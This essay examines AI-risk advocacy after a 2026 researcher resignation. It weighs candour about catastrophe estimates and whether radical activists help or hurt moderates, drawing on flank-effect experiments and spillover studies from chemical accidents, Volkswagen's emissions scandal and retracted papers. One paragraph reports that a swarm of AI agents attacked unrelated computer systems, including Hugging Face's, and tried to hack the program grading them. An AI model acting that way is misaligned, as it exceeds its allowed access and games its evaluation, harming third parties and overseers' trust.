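The best-known recent test of candour began on the evening of 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X from a park bench in San Francisco. He had helped build GPT-4o at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. A week before he quit, he switched from training models to making them safer, but he still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom". According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he left two months before his shares were due to vest.

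Coxon wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was more careful than that phrase suggests. Coxon said the companies' safety work was no match for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

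Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculated that by 13 September the thread had 28 times as many views as the one by Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who had left OpenAI with a similar complaint in 2024.

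Evan Hubinger replied the day after the resignation that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Amodei then said, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment.

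What counted as "extreme" had changed a lot since January, when he thought a substantial slowdown was untenable, and it kept changing. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of them, according to the list in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A demand can evidently go from fringe to company policy in less than a year, so advocates who disown one today may soon make it themselves.

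It is much harder to show that Coxon's candour moved the border. Both of Amodei's reasons predated the resignation, and he had probably been working on a three-step plan for longer than four days. Leike's resignation two years earlier had brought no comparable change of policy, which suggests that events in between caused much of the change. Colleagues had all watched the same alarming summer, so their quick agreement, though it resembles the tipping point in the model, may have had another cause. View counts measure attention, not whether viewers came to trust METR more or less. The border also moved only far enough to include slowing down, not the halt that MIRI wants.

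Frankness did not remove suspicion either. Three days after the essay, Trent (2026) joked in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already had a marketing department called "existential risk". Fortune reported that Coxon denied his posts were a marketing stunt. The shares he gave up are better evidence than his denial, and an executive who stays has no similar evidence to offer.

### Three things that candour can mean

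People who call for candour may want advocates to say how likely they really think disaster is, to sound as confident as the evidence warrants, or to demand action that matches the danger. Hubinger stated his probability and kept his job. Amodei gave no overall probability but asked for action. Soares wants all three, though his critics mostly doubt his view on confidence.

The strongest case is for stating a probability. One commenter on the 2023 essay thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that the risk was real, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause. The commenter would happily press a button that stopped progress towards human-level AI for 50 years, but thought asking governments for a generic pause was bad policy.

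Another commenter gave rough numbers that show how a very worried person can sincerely want something milder than a halt.

| Policy | Commenter's chance of doom |
|---|---|
| No particular policy | 35% |
| The US pauses the scaling-up of models by executive order in 2024 | 25% |
| A good US regulator reviews companies' safety cases | 5% |
| Strong international pause on all AI progress for ten years or more | 3% |

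On these numbers, which the commenter warned were not well considered, a good regulator removes almost as much risk as a worldwide halt and is far easier to get. Leahy and Gabe could easily have mistaken the commenter for someone hiding a wish to stop everything. Paul Christiano, whom they had accused of "the loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, and usually added that this would be costly and would need clearer evidence of risk. When a moderate hedges out of real doubt, accusing them of lying is false and gives outsiders another reason to distrust the whole group.

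Backing a second-best policy isn't necessarily dishonest. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Leahy and Gabe compared it to campaigning for a $15 minimum wage when you want $20, which misleads nobody as long as you don't hide your preference.

Actions can also undercut candid words. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz thought the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Anyone who had read Amodei's essay a month earlier might reasonably have wondered how alarmed the company was.

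Candour most easily goes wrong when people say how confident they are, because they can be sincere and badly mistaken. A speaker who sincerely tells a senator that doom is 95% likely, when the evidence supports 20%, misleads the senator as much as a liar would. Soares says that by cowardice he means what people leave out, not their tone, and he accepts that perceived arrogance can cause a backlash. But he also advises treating the danger as obviously serious, and listeners who don't find it obvious may feel talked down to.

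Dates add to the problem. Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade and Hubinger's estimate to 2036. If everyone is still alive in 2031, critics will probably say that both were wrong, although Hubinger's forecast will have five years left and gives humanity up to a 90% chance of surviving. Even a calibrated 10% forecast of disaster looks like a false alarm nine times out of ten. In January, Mowshowitz had the same worry about Amodei, who had said that AI more capable than Nobel laureates could be one or two years away. Mowshowitz put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at less than 10%, and expected people to remember it as a stupid prediction if it didn't happen. An advocate who always gives the probability along with the date can at least point to it afterwards.

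### The case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that moderate work makes people better at judging the risk. He uses "moderates" for people who look for modest safety measures that AI companies might adopt, and "radicals" for those who want much more burdensome restrictions, such as PauseAI and MIRI. Moderates mostly argue with company researchers who know the subject and notice mistakes. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to grab, so a sloppy argument can go uncorrected for years. Shlegeris doesn't claim that this makes moderates right about strategy, and he is excited about many radical projects.

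If he is right, the advocates who speak most confidently in public tend to be the ones informed critics correct least. But a moderate's critics have blind spots too. Several people replied that spending time with company staff makes it harder to see them as doing harm. One compared the method to looking for your keys under a streetlight, since small technical questions get good feedback partly because they are easier.

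Yudkowsky went further and argued that moderates are selected for believing moderate-sounding things. He cited a 2020 forecast with a median of around 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI, and a report that estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%. The forecast now looks much too slow, and Yudkowsky had said before this became clear that his own median was well before 2050. Defenders answered that he had misdescribed the report and that the forecast had never ruled out an early arrival. Two examples can't show that moderates are usually wrong, but they do show that views that sounded sensible in 2020 weren't necessarily right.

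Other readers objected to the word "radical". One said that using it treats a group as outsiders. Another argued that it assumes the danger is overstated, because few people would call stopping AI radical if everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them. Suggested replacements included "marginalists" and "reformers". A commenter also noted that "moderate" can describe either beliefs or strategies, and a person may be moderate in only one of these. Hubinger, for instance, works an ordinary job even though his estimate of the risk is alarming.

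Shlegeris conceded that moderates who stay on good terms with the companies can't speak as freely about them in public. He shares his harshest opinions privately, sometimes with fairly large groups, so the constraint doesn't much distort his own thinking. He agreed that it has more effect on what the wider group knows. A senator who relies on public statements will never hear those opinions from moderates, and may conclude that only the radicals hold them.

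## The claim that extremists help moderates by contrast

A senator who hears alarming opinions only from radicals may distrust everyone who worries about AI. The same senator may also find a bill on incident reporting sensible compared with a demand to halt AI. Sociologists call it a positive radical flank effect when radicals make the moderates in their movement look better, and a negative one when radicals make the moderates look worse.

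### Who paid for the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study these effects systematically. In his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, he treats a group as radical if outside audiences doubt the legitimacy of its aims, language or tactics. His best-known evidence is about funding and comes from his 1988 book on the US civil rights movement. According to Morgan's (1990) review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Haines ranked seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, with Martin Luther King's organisation fifth, towards the radical end. He then collected figures for what each received from outside supporters, such as foundations, churches, unions and the government, between 1952 and 1970.

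The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, when it should have fallen if donors had blamed the whole movement for its radicals. The most radical groups, meanwhile, began to lose outside income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He made a similar argument about legislation, since the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met the moderates' long-standing demands at a time when many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual methods.

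The data are weak, as Haines admitted. He had to estimate 46% of the outside income or leave it blank, and his seven organisations don't include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although both are important to his argument. Moderates could also have raised more money simply because civil rights had become the biggest story in the country.

Even if Haines was right about the cause, the donations don't show that people trusted the moderates more. A foundation might have funded the Urban League because it feared the alternative, without believing the League any more than before. An AI company might likewise give METR access to its models to keep protesters away, without METR's reputation improving.

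### Bold demands and the Overton window

AI advocates mostly use the idea to defend bold demands. If someone asks for a worldwide halt, a licence for the largest models starts to look like a compromise, as does the slowdown Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026. They often talk about the "Overton window", the range of policies people consider politically acceptable at a given time. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause should be seriously on the table even if governments choose something else.

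Holly Elmore thinks this has already worked. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she writes that when she started PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. Barely three years later, she says, Americans rank the danger of AI as more important than abortion or guns. The Overton window has clearly moved, but AI has also become far more capable in those three years, which could have moved it without the protesters. A wider window also wouldn't necessarily benefit moderates, because voters who warm to a pause might give all the credit to the people who had asked for one.

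The opposing view is common among people who deal with officials. In *tlevin's shortform*, an online post about AI policy, tlevin complains that advocates rely too much on the Overton window and forget that radical proposals can make "you, your allies, and your ideas look unreasonable". tlevin thinks the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for next time, but admits to knowing of little systematic evidence on either side. There is some, but nearly all of it comes from other movements.

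### Radical aims and radical tactics

Historical evidence like Haines's is hard to interpret because a group may turn to drastic tactics when a moderate rival is already winning support. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by inventing the groups. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about one animal rights organisation, whose description varied, and then about a second, moderate one, which was described the same way to everybody. The first organisation wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence.

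The second experiment had 1,656 participants and used two climate groups. The radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table gives average support for the moderate group.

| What people had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
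|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of aims, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had read about peaceful ones, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

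Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because MIRI and PauseAI make radical demands by lawful means, as in the third row of the table. Support for the moderates was higher there than in the first row by 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.8 in the other, and either difference could easily be chance. If the four groups in each experiment were about equal in size, pooling the two gives a gain of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error just over 0.1. Radical demands made by lawful means may therefore help moderates slightly or not at all.

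In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. Radical aims lowered the group's support by 1.93 points.

The researchers think contrast explains the moderates' gain. People who had read about stone-throwing rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, identified with the moderates more, and supported them more. But the climate experiment also showed a sign of contamination. Part of the gain came from people believing that others approved of the moderates, and once the researchers removed that part, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative. Radical tactics can apparently make a person like the moderates slightly less in one way and still like them more overall.

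Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. A voter who sees a blockade on the news and meets a moderate months later may remember only that people in the movement block roads.

### Extreme protest and the wider movement

Two of the same researchers had already found that extreme protest puts people off. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less after reading that its members had blocked highways or vandalised property. They thought the actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less.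 Support fell even among natural sympathisers, according to a summary of the research, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020).

This is consistent with the later experiments, because Feinberg and colleagues asked what people thought of a movement whose members had behaved badly, whereas Simpson and colleagues asked about a separate group whose members had not. For someone who thinks of "the AI safety movement" as a single group, the earlier result applies, and bad behavior by some members reduces support for everyone in it.

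Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that these experiments show every participant one protest, radical or moderate. In real life, radical protests reach far more people, so they might win more support in total even if they win less per viewer. That is a reasonable defence of the radicals' own campaign, but extra attention helps other groups only if the protests' effect on them is positive, and it increases the harm if the effect is negative.

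Radicals can also draw attention away from moderates. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted press mentions of British climate groups. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, which had mostly given up disruption, held a march at least a hundred times larger than any protest by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads and interrupting sports events. Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month.

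The most serious challenge to the contrast effect is a French experiment reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*. A representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure, or no protest. The extreme actions lowered support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme actions. A more moderate climate group did not benefit, although a benefit of 0.14 standard deviations should have been easy to detect in a sample that large.

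Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British experiment with 485 participants, but in an American one with 455 it only lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more experiments, by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. Protesters who blockaded and spray-painted property lost support, but the wider climate movement did not.

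None of these experiments found that radicals lowered support for a separately named moderate group. Any harm to others fell on the movement as a whole or its policies.

### A week on the M25

Studies that use invented groups don't show whether anything similar happens outside a survey. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examines Just Stop Oil's week-long blockade of the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. The polling firm YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a large, long-established environmental charity.

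Social Change Lab, the research organisation behind the survey, reported that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Each one-point increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil was also associated with an increase of 0.14 points in how strongly they identified with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in how strongly they supported it.

Those figures imply a smaller effect than the headline suggests. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points during the fortnight. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives a gain in support of about 0.02 points, but support actually rose by 0.06. So even if the link is entirely causal, greater awareness of the group accounts for only about a third of the increase.

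This link may not be causal. A United Nations climate summit overlapped with the blockade, so anyone who followed the news closely that fortnight would probably have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change in general. The researchers reply that the summit should then also have produced a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, and they found none. This is some reassurance, but the study had no comparison group that missed the protest, and the survey itself put the two organisations side by side. Berglund and colleagues judge that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent".

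German data suggest that the effect depends on the audience. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments for their attitude to Fridays for Future, which organises authorised marches. In the 30 days after the press gave more coverage to Last Generation, a radical group whose members blocked roads, news articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, but comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable.

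There was no clear benefit over longer periods. In left-leaning comments, the accumulated coverage of Last Generation helped the moderates less than coverage of the moderates' own marches did. People who post comments are also an unusual audience, and 88% of the comments in right-leaning outlets were already hostile to Fridays for Future.

### How one scandal can lower trust and raise it

*Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (Schwarz and Bless, 1992), a small experiment in Germany, offers the best explanation of why radicals sometimes help and sometimes hurt. The researchers asked half of the 32 students, none of whom had a party preference, to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a recent West German scandal somewhat like Watergate. All the students then rated, on an 11-point scale, how much they trusted politicians in general and three well-known politicians who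 had played no part in the scandal. Half rated politicians in general first, and the other half rated the three individuals first.

| What students rated | Without recalling the scandal | After recalling the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in general, rated first | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three named politicians, rated first | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Politicians in general, rated second | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Three named politicians, rated second | 4.0 | 3.5 |

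Recalling the scandal lowered trust in politicians in general by 1.6 points and raised trust in the named ones by 0.7. The rise alone is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference between the two changes is well past it.

Schwarz and Bless explain this by what people bring to mind when they judge something. They need a picture of the thing and a standard to compare it with. The disgraced politicians belong to the category "politicians", so they become part of the picture of politicians in general and make it worse. They can't be part of anybody's picture of Hans-Jochen Vogel, one of the three named men, because he is a different person. They lower the standard instead, and Vogel looks better. Psychologists call the first process assimilation and the second contrast. (Assimilation is what this section has called contamination.)

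The bottom half of the table shows that people carry their first judgement over to the next one. Students who had just rated politicians in general badly also gave the named ones slightly lower marks, although that difference could be chance. Those who rated the named politicians first then trusted politicians in general more. A voter who hears the hostile label "doomers" before hearing about METR has already judged the category, and may carry that judgement over to METR.

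All three politicians were well known. Schwarz and Bless expected the scandal to hurt an unknown politician, because people would have only their opinion of politicians in general to judge by. Tirole's model of collective reputation uses different reasoning but also implies that a group's record counts most against the members an audience knows least.

Each cell had only eight students, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but Bless, Igou and colleagues found the same pattern in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*. They also found that both effects shrank when people had other relevant politicians in mind. Any one AI advocate should therefore have less effect, good or bad, on an audience that can name a dozen.

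A real scandal did produce contamination, though. In *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020) surveyed voters before and just after a major scandal broke late in an election campaign. Among the candidate's own supporters, those who knew most about the scandal also lost trust in other politicians. Knowing a lot about one person's offence evidently doesn't stop people from holding it against others.

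### One group or several

An extreme claim can make a moderate look better by contrast only if the audience can tell the moderate from the extremist. It can damage the moderate's reputation only when people can't make that distinction or don't bother to. Whether the claim helps or hurts may therefore depend mostly on how distinct the two seem.

Suppose a share s of listeners judge a moderate advocate separately, and their trust rises by c when an extremist speaks. The others judge the moderate by the group, and their trust falls by a. The average change is

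sc − (1 − s)a,

which is positive only if

s > a/(a + c).

In the scandal experiment, the named politicians gained 0.7 points when students judged them first, and lost 0.5 when students had already judged politicians in general. These figures roughly imply that the extremist helps if more than 42% of listeners judge the moderate separately. An unknown advocate might instead lose as much trust as the whole category did, 1.6 points, which would raise the threshold to 70%.

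The share s varies by advocate as well as by audience. Nearly everyone who has heard of Geoffrey Hinton knows that he isn't Eliezer Yudkowsky, but hardly any voters could tell Yudkowsky apart from a junior researcher with a proposal on incident reporting. One extreme claim could therefore raise trust in famous moderates and lower it in obscure ones. If so, the moderates best placed to complain publicly about extremists are those who suffer least from them. Amodei may be an example, given how reasonable he looked in the popular summary of his January essay.

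Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to moderates to shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if opponents persuaded the public that moderates and extremists were really one group. Berglund and colleagues found the British government and right-leaning newspapers trying to connect Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party, which has far less in common with the group than Friends of the Earth does. Marc Andreessen did much the same in 2023, when he put AI ethicists in the same movement as Yudkowsky, who had endorsed airstrikes on rogue data centers.

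This theory would predict the German comments if right-leaning readers saw climate activists as one group. But those readers may have understood the difference and disliked both groups, so that any news about climate protest annoyed them. Schwarz and Bless suggested that someone who already dislikes an innocent politician may count him among the guilty ones, which would remove the contrast, but they didn't test this. They did have some evidence on whether people would see a politician who resembled the guilty ones as "another crook". One of the three named men had been in scandals before, and students treated him no differently, perhaps because his scandals had been less serious.

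Distinctness also can't be the whole explanation. The French participants had a more moderate group to compare with the vandals, but that group gained nothing. None of the experiments described here tested the role of distinctness directly by varying only how distinct the two groups seemed. The theory is much better at explaining when contrast is possible than at predicting how large it will be.

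### From roadblocks to forecasts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether one AI group's words or actions change how people see another. The closest work tests messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested different themes on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. The study predates Jacob Coxon's resignation by ten months, and most of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. The result might discourage a campaigner from talking about extinction, but it can't show whether METR loses anything when somebody else does. The experiment on AI ethics that Häggström cites doesn't answer that question either, because it measured support for causes.

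The climate results apply only partly to AI, because most arguments about AI extremists concern what they say. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics helped moderates, but they could not confirm that radical aims did. They suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements. On that evidence, MIRI's demand for a halt does little to make a licensing bill more popular. It might still help in a negotiation, where a legislator wants to be seen giving each side something, but the experiments didn't test legislators.

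Contrast may work differently for a forecast of extinction, which is neither a tactic nor an aim. What people compare depends on what they are thinking about. Schwarz and Bless expected that asking students to guess Uwe Barschel's date of birth would have produced no contrast, because the question would have brought him to mind without raising the subject of trust. Similarly, a protester who blocks a road makes other groups look less disruptive, but this gives people no reason to believe those groups' predictions.

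Hinton's 10% sounds calmer beside someone else's 95%, but the comparison could also make it less credible. A listener who thinks the 95% is absurd may take it as evidence of how people in this field arrive at their numbers. One politician's corruption is little evidence about whether Vogel was honest, but two forecasters who rely on the same essays may well be wrong together. The climate studies wouldn't reveal this loss of credibility, because they measured whether people supported and identified with the moderates, not whether they believed them.

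Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil were also far better known to voters than evaluators and policy groups in AI are, although the aides and journalists who deal with the AI groups may know them well. About half of the British public supported Friends of the Earth before the blockade, and 92% of those surveyed had heard of Just Stop Oil after it. Social Change Lab suggested that the effect might work best in large movements whose factions are easy to tell apart.

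Tactics may soon matter more. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. If more of them take such measures, the climate experiments will become a better guide to AI activism, and groups that keep to lawful protest might benefit. PauseAI would then be the moderate group, even though its demands go nearly as far as Stop AI's.

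So far, there is little sign that extremists help moderates by contrast. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a senior member of Stop AI. PauseAI had no part in the threat but still issued a statement condemning violence, as Stop AI did. Reporters likewise expected Elmore to account for the attack on Sam Altman's home.

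Audiences may be learning to make finer distinctions. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, September 2026), a guide to the factions for American public radio's audience, describes a range of competing voices where many people see two sides. Someone who has read it is more likely to contrast moderates with extremists than someone who knows the subject only from Coxon's thread.

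## Whether one member's act costs members who had no part in it

The best measurements of spillover come from business, where accidents have known dates and researchers can track the share prices of companies that weren't involved. Evidence from science is closer to the subject, because scientists, like people who warn about AI, ask others to believe things they can't easily check. None of this evidence involves AI advocates. It can show whether, and roughly how much, blame spreads to people who share only a label or a line of work with the culprit, but applying it to a prediction of extinction requires further argument.

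### Ninety-two chemical accidents

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers then became reluctant to cover any work involving chemicals, even if it posed no hazard to the public. A vice president at Dow Chemical later recalled realising that a company with the best safety record in the world could still suffer if another company had an accident.

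Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), checked whether investors saw it the same way. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 in which somebody was hurt or killed and no other company news could have distorted the results. They left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. Their sample had 735 companies with chemical operations. After each accident, they compared the other companies' share prices over five days with the prices predicted from how each company's shares usually moved with the stock market.

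Over two decades, a company that had an accident lost about 1% of its value on average. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989 it cost them about 1.1%, close to the two-decade average for companies that had accidents. After 1989 their loss was close to zero. By then the industry's trade association had adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to tell people living near their plants about the risks.

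For a company worth $10 billion, a 1.1% loss after a fire at another company's plant is $110 million. Yet hardly any company could have noticed the effect, because the five-day returns had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points and the models explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in them. If advocates lose trust in similar amounts, few of them could trace a cancelled meeting to something a stranger said on television, so their impressions are weak evidence for or against spillovers.

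The rise and fall across the three periods is less reliable than it looks. In the model behind those figures, companies in the same line of business as the accident do about 0.9 points worse than other chemical companies in every period, and only the results for the sample as a whole vary between periods. Adding 0.9 points to each figure gives the results for companies in other lines.

| Period | Same line of business | Other chemical companies |
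|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | −0.3% | +0.6% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | −1.1% | −0.2% |
| After Responsible Care began | about 0 | +0.9% |

A fire at a paint factory is unlikely to raise a fertiliser company's share price, so something unrelated to accidents may have been lifting chemical shares in the 1990s. The first row is also probably based on only about four accidents, since only about 4% of the 30,751 pairs of accidents and bystanders date from before Bhopal. The gap between the two columns is better evidence of spillover, although it shrinks to about 0.6 points once the model allows for other differences between companies and accidents.

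The evidence on Responsible Care itself is stronger, because it holds when Barnett and King allow for anything that affected all companies in a given year. Before the programme, bystanders lost 1.16 points more when a member of the trade association had an accident than when a non-member did. Afterwards, they lost 0.27 points less. The programme reduced the harm that members did to others, but it protected members no more than non-members when another company had an accident.

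This was apparently not because members had cleaned up, since King and Lenox had already found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Barnett and King suspect that the plant tours and other outreach worked because neighbours who already knew the risks learned less from an accident, but they did not measure how much any company told its neighbours.

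Blame can also spread after events more ordinary than Bhopal. Barnett and King cite research from 1985 that found a drug recall by one company lowered the value of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall.

Share prices measure expected profits, though, and profits can fall without anyone thinking worse of the company. The US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it couldn't tell which of them had filled the dumps. An investor who expected another such fee would sell shares even in a company they considered blameless. Similarly, a Senate office that stopped meeting with any AI groups after a security scare would hurt METR without trusting METR's test results any less.

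### What BMW lost when Volkswagen cheated

Car buyers are closer to the general public than investors are. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2019), the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, German brands that Volkswagen did not own, by about 105,000 vehicles, worth about $5.2 billion.

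Bachmann and colleagues concluded that damage to the shared reputation of German cars was the main cause of that loss. They used a model of demand to separate it from two other effects. Some buyers gave up on diesel cars from any maker, which added to the loss, and others chose another German car instead of a Volkswagen, which reduced it. This separation depends on the model, but comparisons with non-German makers and social media posts about the companies pointed in the same direction.

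The case matters here because the shared label, German engineering, was so broad. BMW had no say in how Volkswagen designed its engines, and most buyers could easily tell the two brands apart, yet they seem to have thought less of both. A buyer who knows that BMW isn't Volkswagen can still wonder whether other German engineers have done something similar. In the same way, one advocate's act can probably hurt other advocates even when the public doesn't confuse them with one another.

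### Fraud and honest error in science

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted. They used the subject keywords that professional indexers assign to medical research to find about 60,000 papers on closely related topics that had come out before the retractions. They then compared how often scientists cited these papers after the retractions with how often scientists cited 110,000 others from the same journals and years.

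The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations. Neighbouring papers lost 5.7%, although nobody had found anything wrong with them. The losses grew over the years, with no sign of recovery. The case for restraint depends on the idea that lost trust returns slowly, and these results give that idea some support.

Each neighbour lost about a tenth as many citations as the retracted paper did, but there were about 60 neighbours for every retraction, so together they lost around six times as many citations as the retracted paper. An author who worried only about their own standing would have ignored most of the damage.

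Azoulay and colleagues also recorded why each paper was withdrawn, which makes this the best evidence on whether error and fraud spread differently.

| What was wrong with the retracted paper | Change in citations to its neighbours |
|---|---|
| Plagiarism, duplicate publication or similar, with the findings still sound | none detectable |
| Findings in doubt, often because nobody could repeat them | −8.7% |
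| Findings invalid | −6.2% |
| Findings invalid because of deliberate deception | −7.8% |
| Findings invalid because of an honest mistake | no decline on average |

(The last two rows divide up the third, which also includes cases where the authors' intent was unclear.)

Scientists punished the neighbours of frauds but not those of honest mistakes. If they had only wanted to avoid false results, they should have treated the two alike, since both leave a false result in the literature. Dishonesty alone did not make the damage spread, because the neighbours of plagiarists lost nothing. The damage seems to have spread when scientists had reason to doubt the findings and could not explain the problem as an innocent mistake.

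The researchers considered two explanations. Scientists may have learned from the fraud that the field was less promising than they had thought, or they may have feared for their own reputations if they stayed in it. To tell these apart, the researchers compared citations by academics with citations by company scientists, who presumably care less about what academics think of them. Both groups reduced their citations of the retracted papers to the same extent, but company scientists hardly reduced their citations of the neighbouring papers, while academics did. That suggests stigma played a part, but doesn't prove it, because a fraud might also be a reasonable sign of more fraud nearby, whereas honest mistakes are more likely to be one-offs.

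The effect was largest for the papers most similar to the retracted one. Neighbours that had cited the retracted paper lost 14.8%. In fields that were attracting many new papers before the retraction, neighbours lost 14.4%, against 3.4% elsewhere. AI safety in 2026 is also a very crowded, fast-moving field.

For comparison, *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found that citations to a scientist's earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10% after one of their articles was retracted. The samples differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but strangers who worked on the same topic as a fraud seem to have lost more than half as large a share of their citations as scientists lost on their own unretracted papers.

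Citations are an imperfect measure of trust. A scientist may stop citing a paper because they have moved to another topic. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health also fell in the affected fields, even faster than publication did. For someone who depends on that funding, it may not matter much whether others distrust the field or have left it for other reasons.

### The Climategate emails

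In 2009 a hacker released more than 1,000 emails from a climate research unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed scientists conspiring to manipulate data. Several investigations found no support for this, so any harm to other climate scientists came from an accusation of fraud rather than actual fraud.

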